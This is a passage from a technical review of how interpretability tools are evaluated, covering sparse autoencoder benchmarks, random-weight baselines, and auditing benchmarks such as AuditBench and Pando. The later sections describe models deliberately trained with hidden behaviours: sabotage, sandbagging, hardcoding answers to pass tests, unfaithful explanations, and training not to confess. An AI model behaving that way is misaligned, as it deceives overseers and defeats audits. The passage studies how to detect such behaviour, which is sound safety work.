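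| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

At the standard setting of TPP, the smallest reliable difference between two autoencoders' scores is larger than the score itself. Averaging five runs for each autoencoder would reduce that difference to about 1.5 standard deviations, or 0.015.

Chanin also scored four autoencoders as they trained on Gemma-2-2B. With N = 500, both SCR and TPP fell during training, and SCR fell even at N = 10 for two of the four. Chanin counts this as a clear defect, because it implies that an autoencoder is better before training than after. But a falling score could be right, since training improves reconstruction, and on planted features better reconstruction sometimes came with worse recovery. For SCR, a defect is more likely, given its negative correlations on synthetic data. The stronger evidence against TPP is its noise and its results at N = 10.

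The metrics did worst at comparing small variations on one design, which is the comparison researchers usually want to make. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka autoencoder with three seeds each. Of 34 scores, only seven separated the variants more clearly than chance would, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL. On nine of the remaining scores, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds, so someone who trained each variant only once would have picked a winner largely by luck.

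### Shuffled and random latents

A score can be precise even if it depends on only half of the autoencoder. Chanin took a trained autoencoder with about 16,000 latents and shuffled its decoder directions. Each latent still fired on the same inputs, but added another latent's direction to the reconstruction. A second control had random weights, with a threshold that kept the number of active latents the same.

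| Autoencoder | Sparse probing | Sae-probes | Automated interpretability | TPP | SCR | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.046 | 0.208 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled directions | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.004 | −0.002 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.002 | −0.002 | 0.291 |

Shuffling did not change the scores on either probing test or on automated interpretability, because these scores depend only on when a latent fires. They do not measure whether a latent's direction is right, which matters when using it to steer a model. The random autoencoder's scores are also high enough to mislead, since a probing accuracy of 0.74 looks like modest success when guessing gives 0.5.

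RAVEL detects both kinds of damage. The score of 0.29 is below the roughly 0.5 that an intervention with no effect would get on the original version of the test, so the shuffled directions probably corrupt the activation and disrupt the model's recall of the other attributes too. The drop shows that the autoencoder is broken, but a less drastic fault might be harder to detect.

### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

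Korznikov and colleagues used a subtler control on real activations. They kept part of an autoencoder at or near its random starting values and trained the rest. One version has a frozen decoder, so its latents' directions stay random. A second has a frozen encoder, so each latent responds to a random projection, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder. The third has a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points.

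In their headline comparison, these baselines score 0.87 against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders on automated interpretability (the body of the paper has 0.88), 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. They conclude that such scores cannot establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

The headline figures come from more than one baseline. The frozen decoder scored the 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on RAVEL, while the soft-frozen decoder scored the 0.73 on RAVEL and 0.66 on probing.

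How random the soft-frozen decoder is also needs a closer look. A vector of length 1 with a similarity of 0.8 to its start **u** has the form

**w** = 0.8**u** + 0.6**v**,

where **v** is perpendicular to **u** and training can choose it freely. The 0.6 follows from 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. So 36% of the squared length can be learned, and the table shows how much this matters. It gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active at a time.

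| Version | Largest new component of a direction | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Similarity to start at least 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| At least 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| At least 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen decoder, random with the data's covariance | 0 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
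| Frozen encoder | 1 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Allowing a new component of just 0.31 closes about 60% of the gap in explained variance between a uniformly random decoder and a trained one, and most of the gap on RAVEL. A fully frozen decoder does much worse, even when its random directions follow the covariance of real activations (0.57 here and 0.58 for JumpReLU, against 0.85). The soft-frozen version's good scores are therefore weak evidence that random directions are enough.

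Korznikov and colleagues defend the 0.8 limit by calculating that, in 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any latent can reach a given feature's exact direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a latent can still partly align with the feature. By the formula for random directions, the nearest of 73,728 starting points has a similarity of about 0.10 to a given feature, and turning it as far as the limit allows raises that to 0.68. This is within the range of MCCs, 0.56 to 0.79, that trained autoencoders had in Chanin's synthetic test.

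For automated interpretability and probing, the frozen encoder is a better null baseline than the frozen decoder, because Chanin's shuffling test showed that neither score depends on the decoder. The soft-frozen version is the wrong control here because its encoder trains freely, so its latents still learn what to fire on. The frozen encoder did clearly worse than the trained autoencoder. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7 on automated interpretability, while the trained autoencoder averaged 0.90. Probes on the five best latents reached 0.73 with the frozen encoder and 0.85 with the trained autoencoder.

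The trained autoencoders also did better in statistical tests than the word "match" implies. Across models and layers, they were significantly better than the frozen versions in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With only three seeds per version, the remaining comparisons don't establish that the two are equal. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on RAVEL, about what making no edit would score, so none of the autoencoders, trained or frozen, could edit the model there.

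An autoencoder whose directions are mostly random can come within a few points of a trained one on a standard benchmark, so a two-point gain over an older design doesn't show that a new one finds more of the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that anyone proposing a design should report its margin over the frozen versions.

### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

Automated interpretability replaces reading by eye with a score, but the score depends on which texts the describer has to sort. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 ways of scoring a description of a single neuron or latent. Its example is a pet neuron that fires on the first three of six pictures (dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey, flamingo).

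| Description | Share of firings that fit it | Share of fitting pictures that fire the neuron | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The first column is the neuron's precision, which people estimate when they look at the inputs that activate the neuron most and ask whether a description fits them. (Oikarinen and colleagues call this recall because they treat the description as the predictor.) "Animal" scores as well as "pet" on this measure because nobody looks at the animals that don't activate the neuron. The second column has the opposite bias, so "dog" and "cat" score as well as "pet".

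From this example they derived two tests. The first removes a random half of a neuron's correct labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The second adds random labels to the correct ones until there are twice as many, which imitates a description that is too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 metrics did so reliably: F1, the Jaccard index, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve.

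AUROC failed because most neurons fire rarely. Suppose a neuron fires on one input in 1,000, and a perfect description is altered so that it also labels an equal number of wrong inputs as positive. Its F1 falls from 1 to 0.67, but its AUROC falls only to 0.9995. Correlation also failed when half the sample consisted of inputs that strongly activate the neuron, a common way to reduce the amount of labelling.

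Oikarinen and colleagues also checked the metrics on neurons with known functions, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. They used each metric to score every pairing of neuron and description, then measured how consistently the right pairings scored highest, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation got 0.88, F1 got 0.81, the share of firings that fit the description got 0.67, and correlation on the skewed sample got 0.66.

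The automated test that Korznikov and colleagues ran is open to the same bias, because 50 of its 100 texts activate the latent and the other 50 are random texts that do not. For example, a latent that fires only on texts about golden retrievers, one text in 1,000, might be described only as "dogs". If 2% of all texts mention dogs, the description fits all 50 activating texts and, on average, one of the others, so it scores 99% accuracy. But in ordinary text, only 5% of the passages that fit the description would activate the latent.

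A high score also does not mean that a latent would reappear in another training run. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on between 5 million and 500 million activations. Automated interpretability scores showed no steady trend as the amount of data grew, and less data sometimes gave better scores. But for one autoencoder design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents with a close counterpart in the 500-million version rose from 2% at 5 million activations to 29% at 50 million. Choosing activations that were far apart, instead of at random, improved automated interpretability in 79% of comparisons but made reconstruction worse. Agreement with a larger run is not ground truth, because both runs could contain the same error. But a latent that disappears when the amount of data changes is unlikely to be a feature of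 the model, even if it is easy to describe.

### Readable patterns where there is nothing to find

Korznikov and colleagues also read the latents of their partly random autoencoders. Some responded to expressions about future events and deadlines, others to measurements and quantities or to words for kindness. These examples were among the best of 200 latents, and one came from an autoencoder with a frozen encoder. For the image model CLIP, they compared the pictures that activate trained latents with the pictures that activate random ones. Some trained latents looked clearer in two of the four layers, but many in the other two were as ambiguous as the random ones.

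The network itself can be random too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reviews several such cases. Sparse autoencoders find apparently interpretable features in untrained transformers. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, can still look sensible after the classifier's weights are randomised. The paper reserves the name "dead salmon" for results like these, in which a full analysis of a system known to lack the mechanism still produces an explanation. A random network provides negative ground truth, because the right answer is that it has learned nothing.

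These explanations can be accurate. As with BERT, information about the words survives the random layers, so a latent can fire on "deadline" and be correctly labeled that way. But this doesn't show that the network has learned anything about deadlines. The paper calls this error a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim, and distinguishes it from statistical noise. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes correlations that arose by luck, but it doesn't remove an effect that is well above chance but no larger than in a random network.

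A control can also keep the training and remove only the proposed mechanism. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of control on models that reason in latent thoughts, like the chess model discussed earlier. One such model, Coconut, answers questions about which items in a network of statements are connected. After each thought, the model gives more probability to the items that lead to the target. Earlier researchers interpreted this as breadth-first search, in which the model explores several branches at once.

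Aswal and colleagues trained a control on the same schedule but replaced the thoughts with fixed learned tokens, so nothing was fed back. The control showed the same pattern, while a Coconut model that kept its thoughts but had a disturbed training schedule showed the reverse. The pattern therefore seems to come from the schedule. In arithmetic, researchers had found correct intermediate results in the thoughts of another model, CODI, and compared the thoughts to a scratchpad. The control with fixed tokens contained such results even more often.

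They then removed the thoughts at test time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Connections, with thoughts | Connections, without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, disturbed schedule | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Fixed tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

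On the connections task, where the search pattern had been persuasive, Coconut hardly relies on its thoughts. A model might compute the answer another way when its thoughts are missing, so Aswal and colleagues also copied thoughts from one run into a run on a different question. On this task, that did nothing to restore the first run's answer. On arithmetic, the thoughts clearly matter to Coconut and CODI, but the readable intermediate results are poor evidence of how they matter, because they also appear in the control. However, the control may carry out its own search in the fixed positions. The pattern would then be a real sign of search, and only the claim about the feedback's role would be wrong.

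### The dispute over legible neurons

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons in modern networks can be read directly, without a sparse autoencoder. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and in 2019 helped find the evidence that persuaded many researchers of the opposite. The best-known example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It seemed to combine two unrelated things, as superposition predicts. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both have in common.

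The essay attributes much of the old confusion to flaws in the architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and data the same, and found 99–100% of those neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In the smaller ones, a single neuron covers many kinds of car, whereas under superposition we would expect unrelated things to share a neuron.

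Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B classed about 90% of neurons as having one main job, counting the positive and negative sides separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures are not directly comparable because the models, tools and standard have all changed. Cammarata says the new percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and what qualifies as a single job, and offers them only as a rough indication.

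A second Goodfire paper has tests that rely less on judgement. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a newer Qwen model with three results:

- Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.
- Most neurons have either a single function or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect. The researchers identified functions by tracing which other neurons drive a neuron and which use its output.
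- AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge model used these to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

The 95% figure has the same weakness as the golden retriever example, because random text is easy to tell apart even with a description that is too broad. Two further tests partly make up for this. In the first, agents used the descriptions to write new texts, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that is too broad should do worse here, since many texts that fit it would not activate the neuron. However, an agent could get around this by trying many texts and keeping the best. In the second test, a model predicted a neuron's activations from its description, and the researchers replaced the real values in the network with the predicted ones. This recovered 73% of the recoverable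 damage from deleting the neuron. This test is the most demanding, because it checks how strongly the neuron fires and whether that matters to the output. It covers only strong activations, where Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence.

Independent work supports part of the case. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and used neurons to trace circuits. In MIB, autoencoder latents were also generally no better than raw neurons for locating a known variable. These results show that neurons are a workable unit, but not that people can read most of them correctly.

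The critics object mainly to Cammarata's conclusions. In *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford University describes the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right. Every transistor in the chip that Jonas and Kording studied is a simple switch, but labeling all 3,510 of them would not explain how the chip runs Donkey Kong.

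testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a short reply on the forum LessWrong, asks which texts the Goodfire results come from. People want interpretability in order to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so a description that works on ordinary text may fail where it matters most. The reply proposes tests on random words, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes a baseline, which is whether the description predicts the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt. A narrow set of texts can make a wrong label look right, as in the earlier example of the male doctors.

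### What only inspection turns up

The benchmarks above are also limited because each starts from a list of concepts written beforehand. One neuron that Cammarata describes first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Such a list is unlikely to include that combination. The neuron would look imprecise if probed for "iy" and incomplete if probed for home improvement. Following it through training shows how one use developed from another.

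Reading examples by eye can also expose a fault in the measuring tool. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to respond to several unrelated things, but many of the odd cases were places where the next word was "boat". The tool missed the connection because it considered only the preceding text. A score computed with that tool would have treated the neuron's responses as unrelated, and more data would not have corrected the error.

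The labels themselves may be the problem. Linear probes for black and white discs in Othello-GPT scored low, but the low score didn't show that "mine" and "yours" were better labels. The "previous-token head" in Pythia came into doubt only after a check on ordinary text.

The cat-and-car neuron shows why such observations need testing. Cammarata looked at the same model twice, several years apart, and reached opposite conclusions, each of which seemed convincing at the time. The two readings can be tested because they predict different responses. If the neuron detects a V shape, it should respond to pictures that contain a V but no cat or car, and respond less to cats and cars photographed from angles that hide the shape.

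## Hidden behaviours and decision rules implanted by training

Most of the tests so far concern one part of a network, such as a latent, an edge or a direction. But someone deciding whether to release a language model needs to know whether it behaves badly in situations nobody has thought to test. To score methods on finding such behaviour, researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model and see whether an investigator who does not know about it can find it. The implanted behaviour is the ground truth, and a tool's score is its *uplift*, the difference it makes to the investigator's success.

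### From human teams to automated investigators

In an *auditing game*, teams of people investigate a model. In the best-known game, Marks and colleagues (2025) used a model they had trained to please reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. Three of the four teams found this hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams used several techniques, including sparse autoencoders, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits their success to inspecting features. In another 2025 game, querying the models was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

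Four teams are too small a sample for comparing tools, and a team cannot repeat the game once it has learned the answer. AI agents can repeat it as often as needed. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. It found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours.

These scores count only detections. An investigator who reported sabotage in every model would catch every case, so a fair test also needs models with nothing to find. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two such models. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the benign ones. However, the three models were not trained to conceal their sabotage. With only two benign models, an auditor who wrongly flags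 half of all benign models would also still clear both a quarter of the time.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare tools across many models. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained each into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. One used conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. The other used 40,000 invented documents that describe the model as having the behaviour. The models often revealed the behaviour when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues also trained them not to, using a weaker and a stronger method. This gave four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total.

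The investigator is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. By default it can only chat with the model it is investigating. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses, and a judge model counts the run as a success if any of them describes the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
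|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text that the model writes outside the chat format, from many automatically written prompts | 58.0% |
| Messages that the model writes in the user's place, from many such prompts | 53.2% |
| Answers with an opening chosen for the model, from many such prompts | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques, with the investigator writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
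| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools only query the model. They did not help when the investigator had to write its own prompts, so much of their value comes from the second model that writes varied prompts for the investigator.

Five of the tools read or change activations: a sparse autoencoder, two kinds of steering, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations) and the *logit lens*, which gives the words the model would predict if an activation came from the last layer. Their average uplift depended on how the model was trained.

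| Training data | Training against confession | Average uplift from the five tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | about 0 |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The success of the best query-only tool also depended heavily on the training data. This tool, which has the model write text outside the chat format, led to success on 87% and 83% of runs with the two groups of models trained on documents. Since the overall rate was 58%, the average for models trained on demonstrations must be about 31%. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may write more such documents outside the chat format. These reveal the training data, so the tool would help less if a behaviour had arisen in some other way.

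The success rates need a null baseline. An agent that submitted the same ten guesses every time would succeed on 29% of the models without querying them, if those guesses covered four of the 14 behaviours. This makes the 35.5% for chat alone less impressive. Comparisons between tools are still fair, since the agent gets ten guesses with every tool.

A tool can reveal useful evidence and still give low uplift if the investigator agent doesn't make good use of it. One hidden behaviour was hardcoding the expected answers so that code passed impossible tests. The sparse autoencoder surfaced features about competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. Honesty steering made models report faults they did not have, which led the investigator to pursue false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference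 between what a tool reveals and what an agent achieves with it. They think the gap may narrow as agents improve.

### Credit for what the model would have said anyway

Uplift can also overstate a tool's contribution. On one group of models that oppose AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features led it to ask about AI policy, and in 15 with each of two query-only tools. The information was available from the models' answers, and the autoencoder helped the investigator ask for it.

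*Pando* calls this problem the *elicitation confounder*. Suppose an investigator already has some of the model's answers and any explanation it gives. Let I be the information, in nats, that a tool's output adds about the model's answer to a new question. The paper proves that

0 ≤ best possible gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2).

A gain of five percentage points therefore requires I to be at least 0.005 nats. If the model's explanation already contains everything the tool reveals, I is zero, and the tool can only help investigators make fuller use of what they already knew.

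The researchers trained a hidden decision rule into Gemma-2-2B to control what the model explains. One set of models decides whether to buy a car described by ten fields, five with two possible values (such as new or used) and five numeric (such as price). The rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of these fields. For example, a model might say yes to new cars under $40,000 and used cars under $15,000. A second set of models chooses films, and a third judges whether a request violates a policy.

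The models differ in what they learned to say after the answer:

- *Faithful* models give the true reason, such as "yes, because condition = New".
- *Unfaithful* models give a reason from a different rule that shares no fields with the true one, such as "yes, because brand = Toyota".
- The remaining models learned only to answer yes or no.

There are 20 models for each combination of scenario, number of fields and kind of explanation, or 720 in total. Each follows its rule on more than 95% of validation examples.

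The investigator, GPT-5.1, receives the model's answers to ten random inputs and one tool's output on the same inputs, and cannot make further queries. It writes down the rule it infers, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 more inputs. The main score is the share of these 90 predictions that match the model's answers. A second score, field F1, measures how well the fields named in the inferred rule match those in the true rule.

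| What the investigator had besides ten answers | Accuracy, no explanation | Accuracy, faithful | Accuracy, unfaithful | Field F1, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 0.62 |
| The model's continuation after "because" | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 0.66 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 0.78 |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% | 0.74 |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 0.62 |
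| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% | 0.63 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 0.60 |
| Vote among decision trees that fit the ten answers | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 0.68 |

Asking the model works better than any internal method when it explains itself truthfully. Otherwise, gradients and relevance patching are the only internal methods that help. Gradients measure how much a small change to each field would shift the model's preference between yes and no, and relevance patching does something similar with a modified calculation. None of the other three internal methods improves on using the ten answers alone by more than half a point.

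Voting among decision trees (last row of the table) nearly matches relevance patching on unfaithful models. It needs no access to the model's internals, only the knowledge that the rule is a tree. An investigator who knew the form of the rule could therefore have achieved much of the gain in accuracy from the ten answers.

Field F1 shows a clearer advantage for relevance patching, but this metric has weaknesses too. An agent that always listed all ten fields would score 0.57 on four-field rules, the same as relevance patching. That agent would do much worse on rules with fewer fields, scoring 0.18 on one-field rules, where relevance patching scores 0.99.

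Finding the right fields is not enough to predict the answers. A tree with four fields has 15 tests, and ten examples cannot determine all their thresholds, so even relevance patching reached only 61% accuracy on these rules. Its lead over predicting from the ten example answers alone was largest on rules with two fields, at 6.5 points. With three example answers instead of ten, the lead averaged about 10 points on models that gave no explanation or a false one.

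The researchers also scored the tools without an investigator, which avoids the tool-to-agent gap. They checked whether each tool's importance scores separate the fields used in the rule from the other fields. The AUROC was above 0.79 for gradients and relevance patching but about 0.50, or chance, for sparse autoencoders, so a better investigator would not have helped the autoencoders. The logit lens scores depended mostly on the field itself, whether or not the rule used it. These readouts seem to reflect that the prompt mentions a price, while gradients reflect whether the price affects the decision.

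### Traces that training leaves behind

All these tests assume that an implanted behaviour resembles one learned in ordinary training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a reason to doubt this. They ran 33 model organisms and the original models on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference translated into words such as "culinary", and adding it to the activations made the model write about cakes.

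An agent identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases when it had these traces and five questions, 82% when it had only the traces, and 39% when it had 50 questions but no traces.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so a constant shift towards that subject reduces the error on all of them. When they removed the shift, the models did worse on the training data, and two of the three did better on ordinary text. Broad training for chat left little or no trace. A tool that finds a behaviour through these traces is detecting narrow training, so it would not help with a behaviour that emerged from varied data.

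They suggest mixing unrelated text into the training data as a remedy. When the two were mixed in equal parts, their agents could reliably name only the general subject, although some models also learned the false facts less well. Szablewski and colleagues got less consistent results. In eight comparisons with an activation oracle, mixing made the behaviour harder to find in two, made it easier to find in two, and made little difference in four.

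### One behaviour, many internal states

Szablewski and colleagues trained small models to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever the subject is military. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, with few exceptions. They also trained "students", which had a different design and learned the quirk from another model's answers. The table shows how often an investigator using an activation oracle identified the quirk.

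| How the model acquired the quirk | Identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, with the quirk worked into the model's original training on pairs of better and worse answers | 10.8% |
| Student of a model trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Student of a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Student of a model trained on pairs of answers | 5.6% |

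Retraining on the same data in a different order barely changed the scores, so chance does not explain these differences. The ranking of training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and sometimes the base model. The models have about a billion parameters and innocuous quirks, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models. But the results show that model organisms with the same behaviour can represent it differently, so a tool's score on one is a poor predictor of its score on another.

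Training can also damage a model in ways that affect the score. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 of the Pando models that had learned only to answer yes or no. These models' chat quality was 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning was easy to tell from the original's. When asked to justify a decision, one model gave no reason. Such a model may be hard to question because training has damaged its ability to explain anything, rather than because it is hiding a rule.

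Wang and colleagues retrained these models with pairs of better and worse answers, which repaired much of the damage. The logit lens improved most at revealing the rule where general ability recovered most. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, it also did better on those that had kept more general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). Damage to the models may therefore explain some of the logit lens's poor results on Pando. But the evidence is correlational, and changing the training method changes more than the amount of damage.

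Even the behavioural label needs checking, because if a model hardly shows its supposed behaviour, a tool that finds nothing may be right. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used smaller versions of the AuditBench models and kept only seven that clearly showed their behaviour when compared with the original model.

Kane and colleagues also tested their method on behaviours that nobody implanted. They train a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour, expecting a model that already has the behaviour to learn it faster. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that make a Qwen model claim to have run code when it had not, but none that make it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Training 5% of the adjustable weights achieved 64% of the full-training score for false claims about code,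 and 0% for the other two behaviours. The method requires the auditor to suspect the right behaviour, and the labels for which behaviours the model already has depend on how thorough the earlier search was.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gets its ground truth for natural behaviours from experiments. The pipeline samples 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and an AI agent picks out unexpected behaviour. Another agent then edits the prompt and samples again to see what the behaviour depends on.

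In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function, randomNum(max, min), that returns a random whole number. The call randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11, but the model misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, apparently misled by the parameter names "max" and "min". After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues turn each experiment into a claim that a certain edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard the cases in between. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the conversation and the claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. If given a tool, the predictor can also make up to five calls to examine the model's activations. The table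 gives the AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma. A natural-language autoencoder is a model that describes activations in prose.

| What the predictor had besides the conversation | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

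No tool improved the predictions, and two made Gemini's clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, with Opus as the predictor. Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of calls and had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings, but found no improvement.

The tools did change the predictions. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones, because the autoencoder's descriptions made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. The descriptions usually mentioned both what was edited and the behaviour, but a judge model found an explicit causal link between them for only 3 of 479 true claims.

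In an earlier run, such descriptions misled the predictor. Gemma had filled in the name of a streamer, "xqc", by copying a default value from an unrelated tool in its prompt. The autoencoder described famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the autoencoder, the predictor had detected that the name appeared nowhere else.

Karvonen and colleagues think the same kinds of tools do better on implanted behaviours than on natural ones because an investigator can search a narrowly trained model's activations for concepts that are absent from the prompt. Natural behaviours are often caused by something in the prompt, so a tool that lists active concepts mostly repeats what the predictor can already read.

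Testing on behaviours that were not implanted avoids the traces of narrow training and covers a wide range of causes that no researcher chose. But the labels then describe how the output depends on the input, not the model's internal state. Anyone who can run the model could also edit the input and observe the effect instead of predicting it. Karvonen and colleagues defend the task as a stand-in for questions that no experiment can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so. They also cannot say what a perfect score would be, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

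To be included, a behaviour had to occur in at least 30% of responses and have a concrete cause, which excludes the rare behaviours that an audit most needs to find. The predictor also receives a hypothesis, whereas the AuditBench investigator has to think of one. Tools might still be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this is often necessary. For four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, they gave older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, the models named the same cause within three guesses at least 60% of the time.

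The study did not test gradients, the one kind of internal method that worked on Pando. Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read activations, because a tool that changes the prompt or the activations could come close to running the experiment whose result it is supposed to predict. A gradient estimates the effect of a small change without making it, so it is a borderline case under that rule. It is also the most obvious candidate for supplying the causal link that the other tools' outputs lacked.

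## Language models that describe activations, scored on secrets and marked beliefs

Activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders, two of the tools that failed to improve predictions about natural behaviours, describe the contents of an activation in words. An investigator's success depends on more than the tool, so researchers have also scored the descriptions themselves, using models for which they know the right answer.

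### Activations as input to a language model

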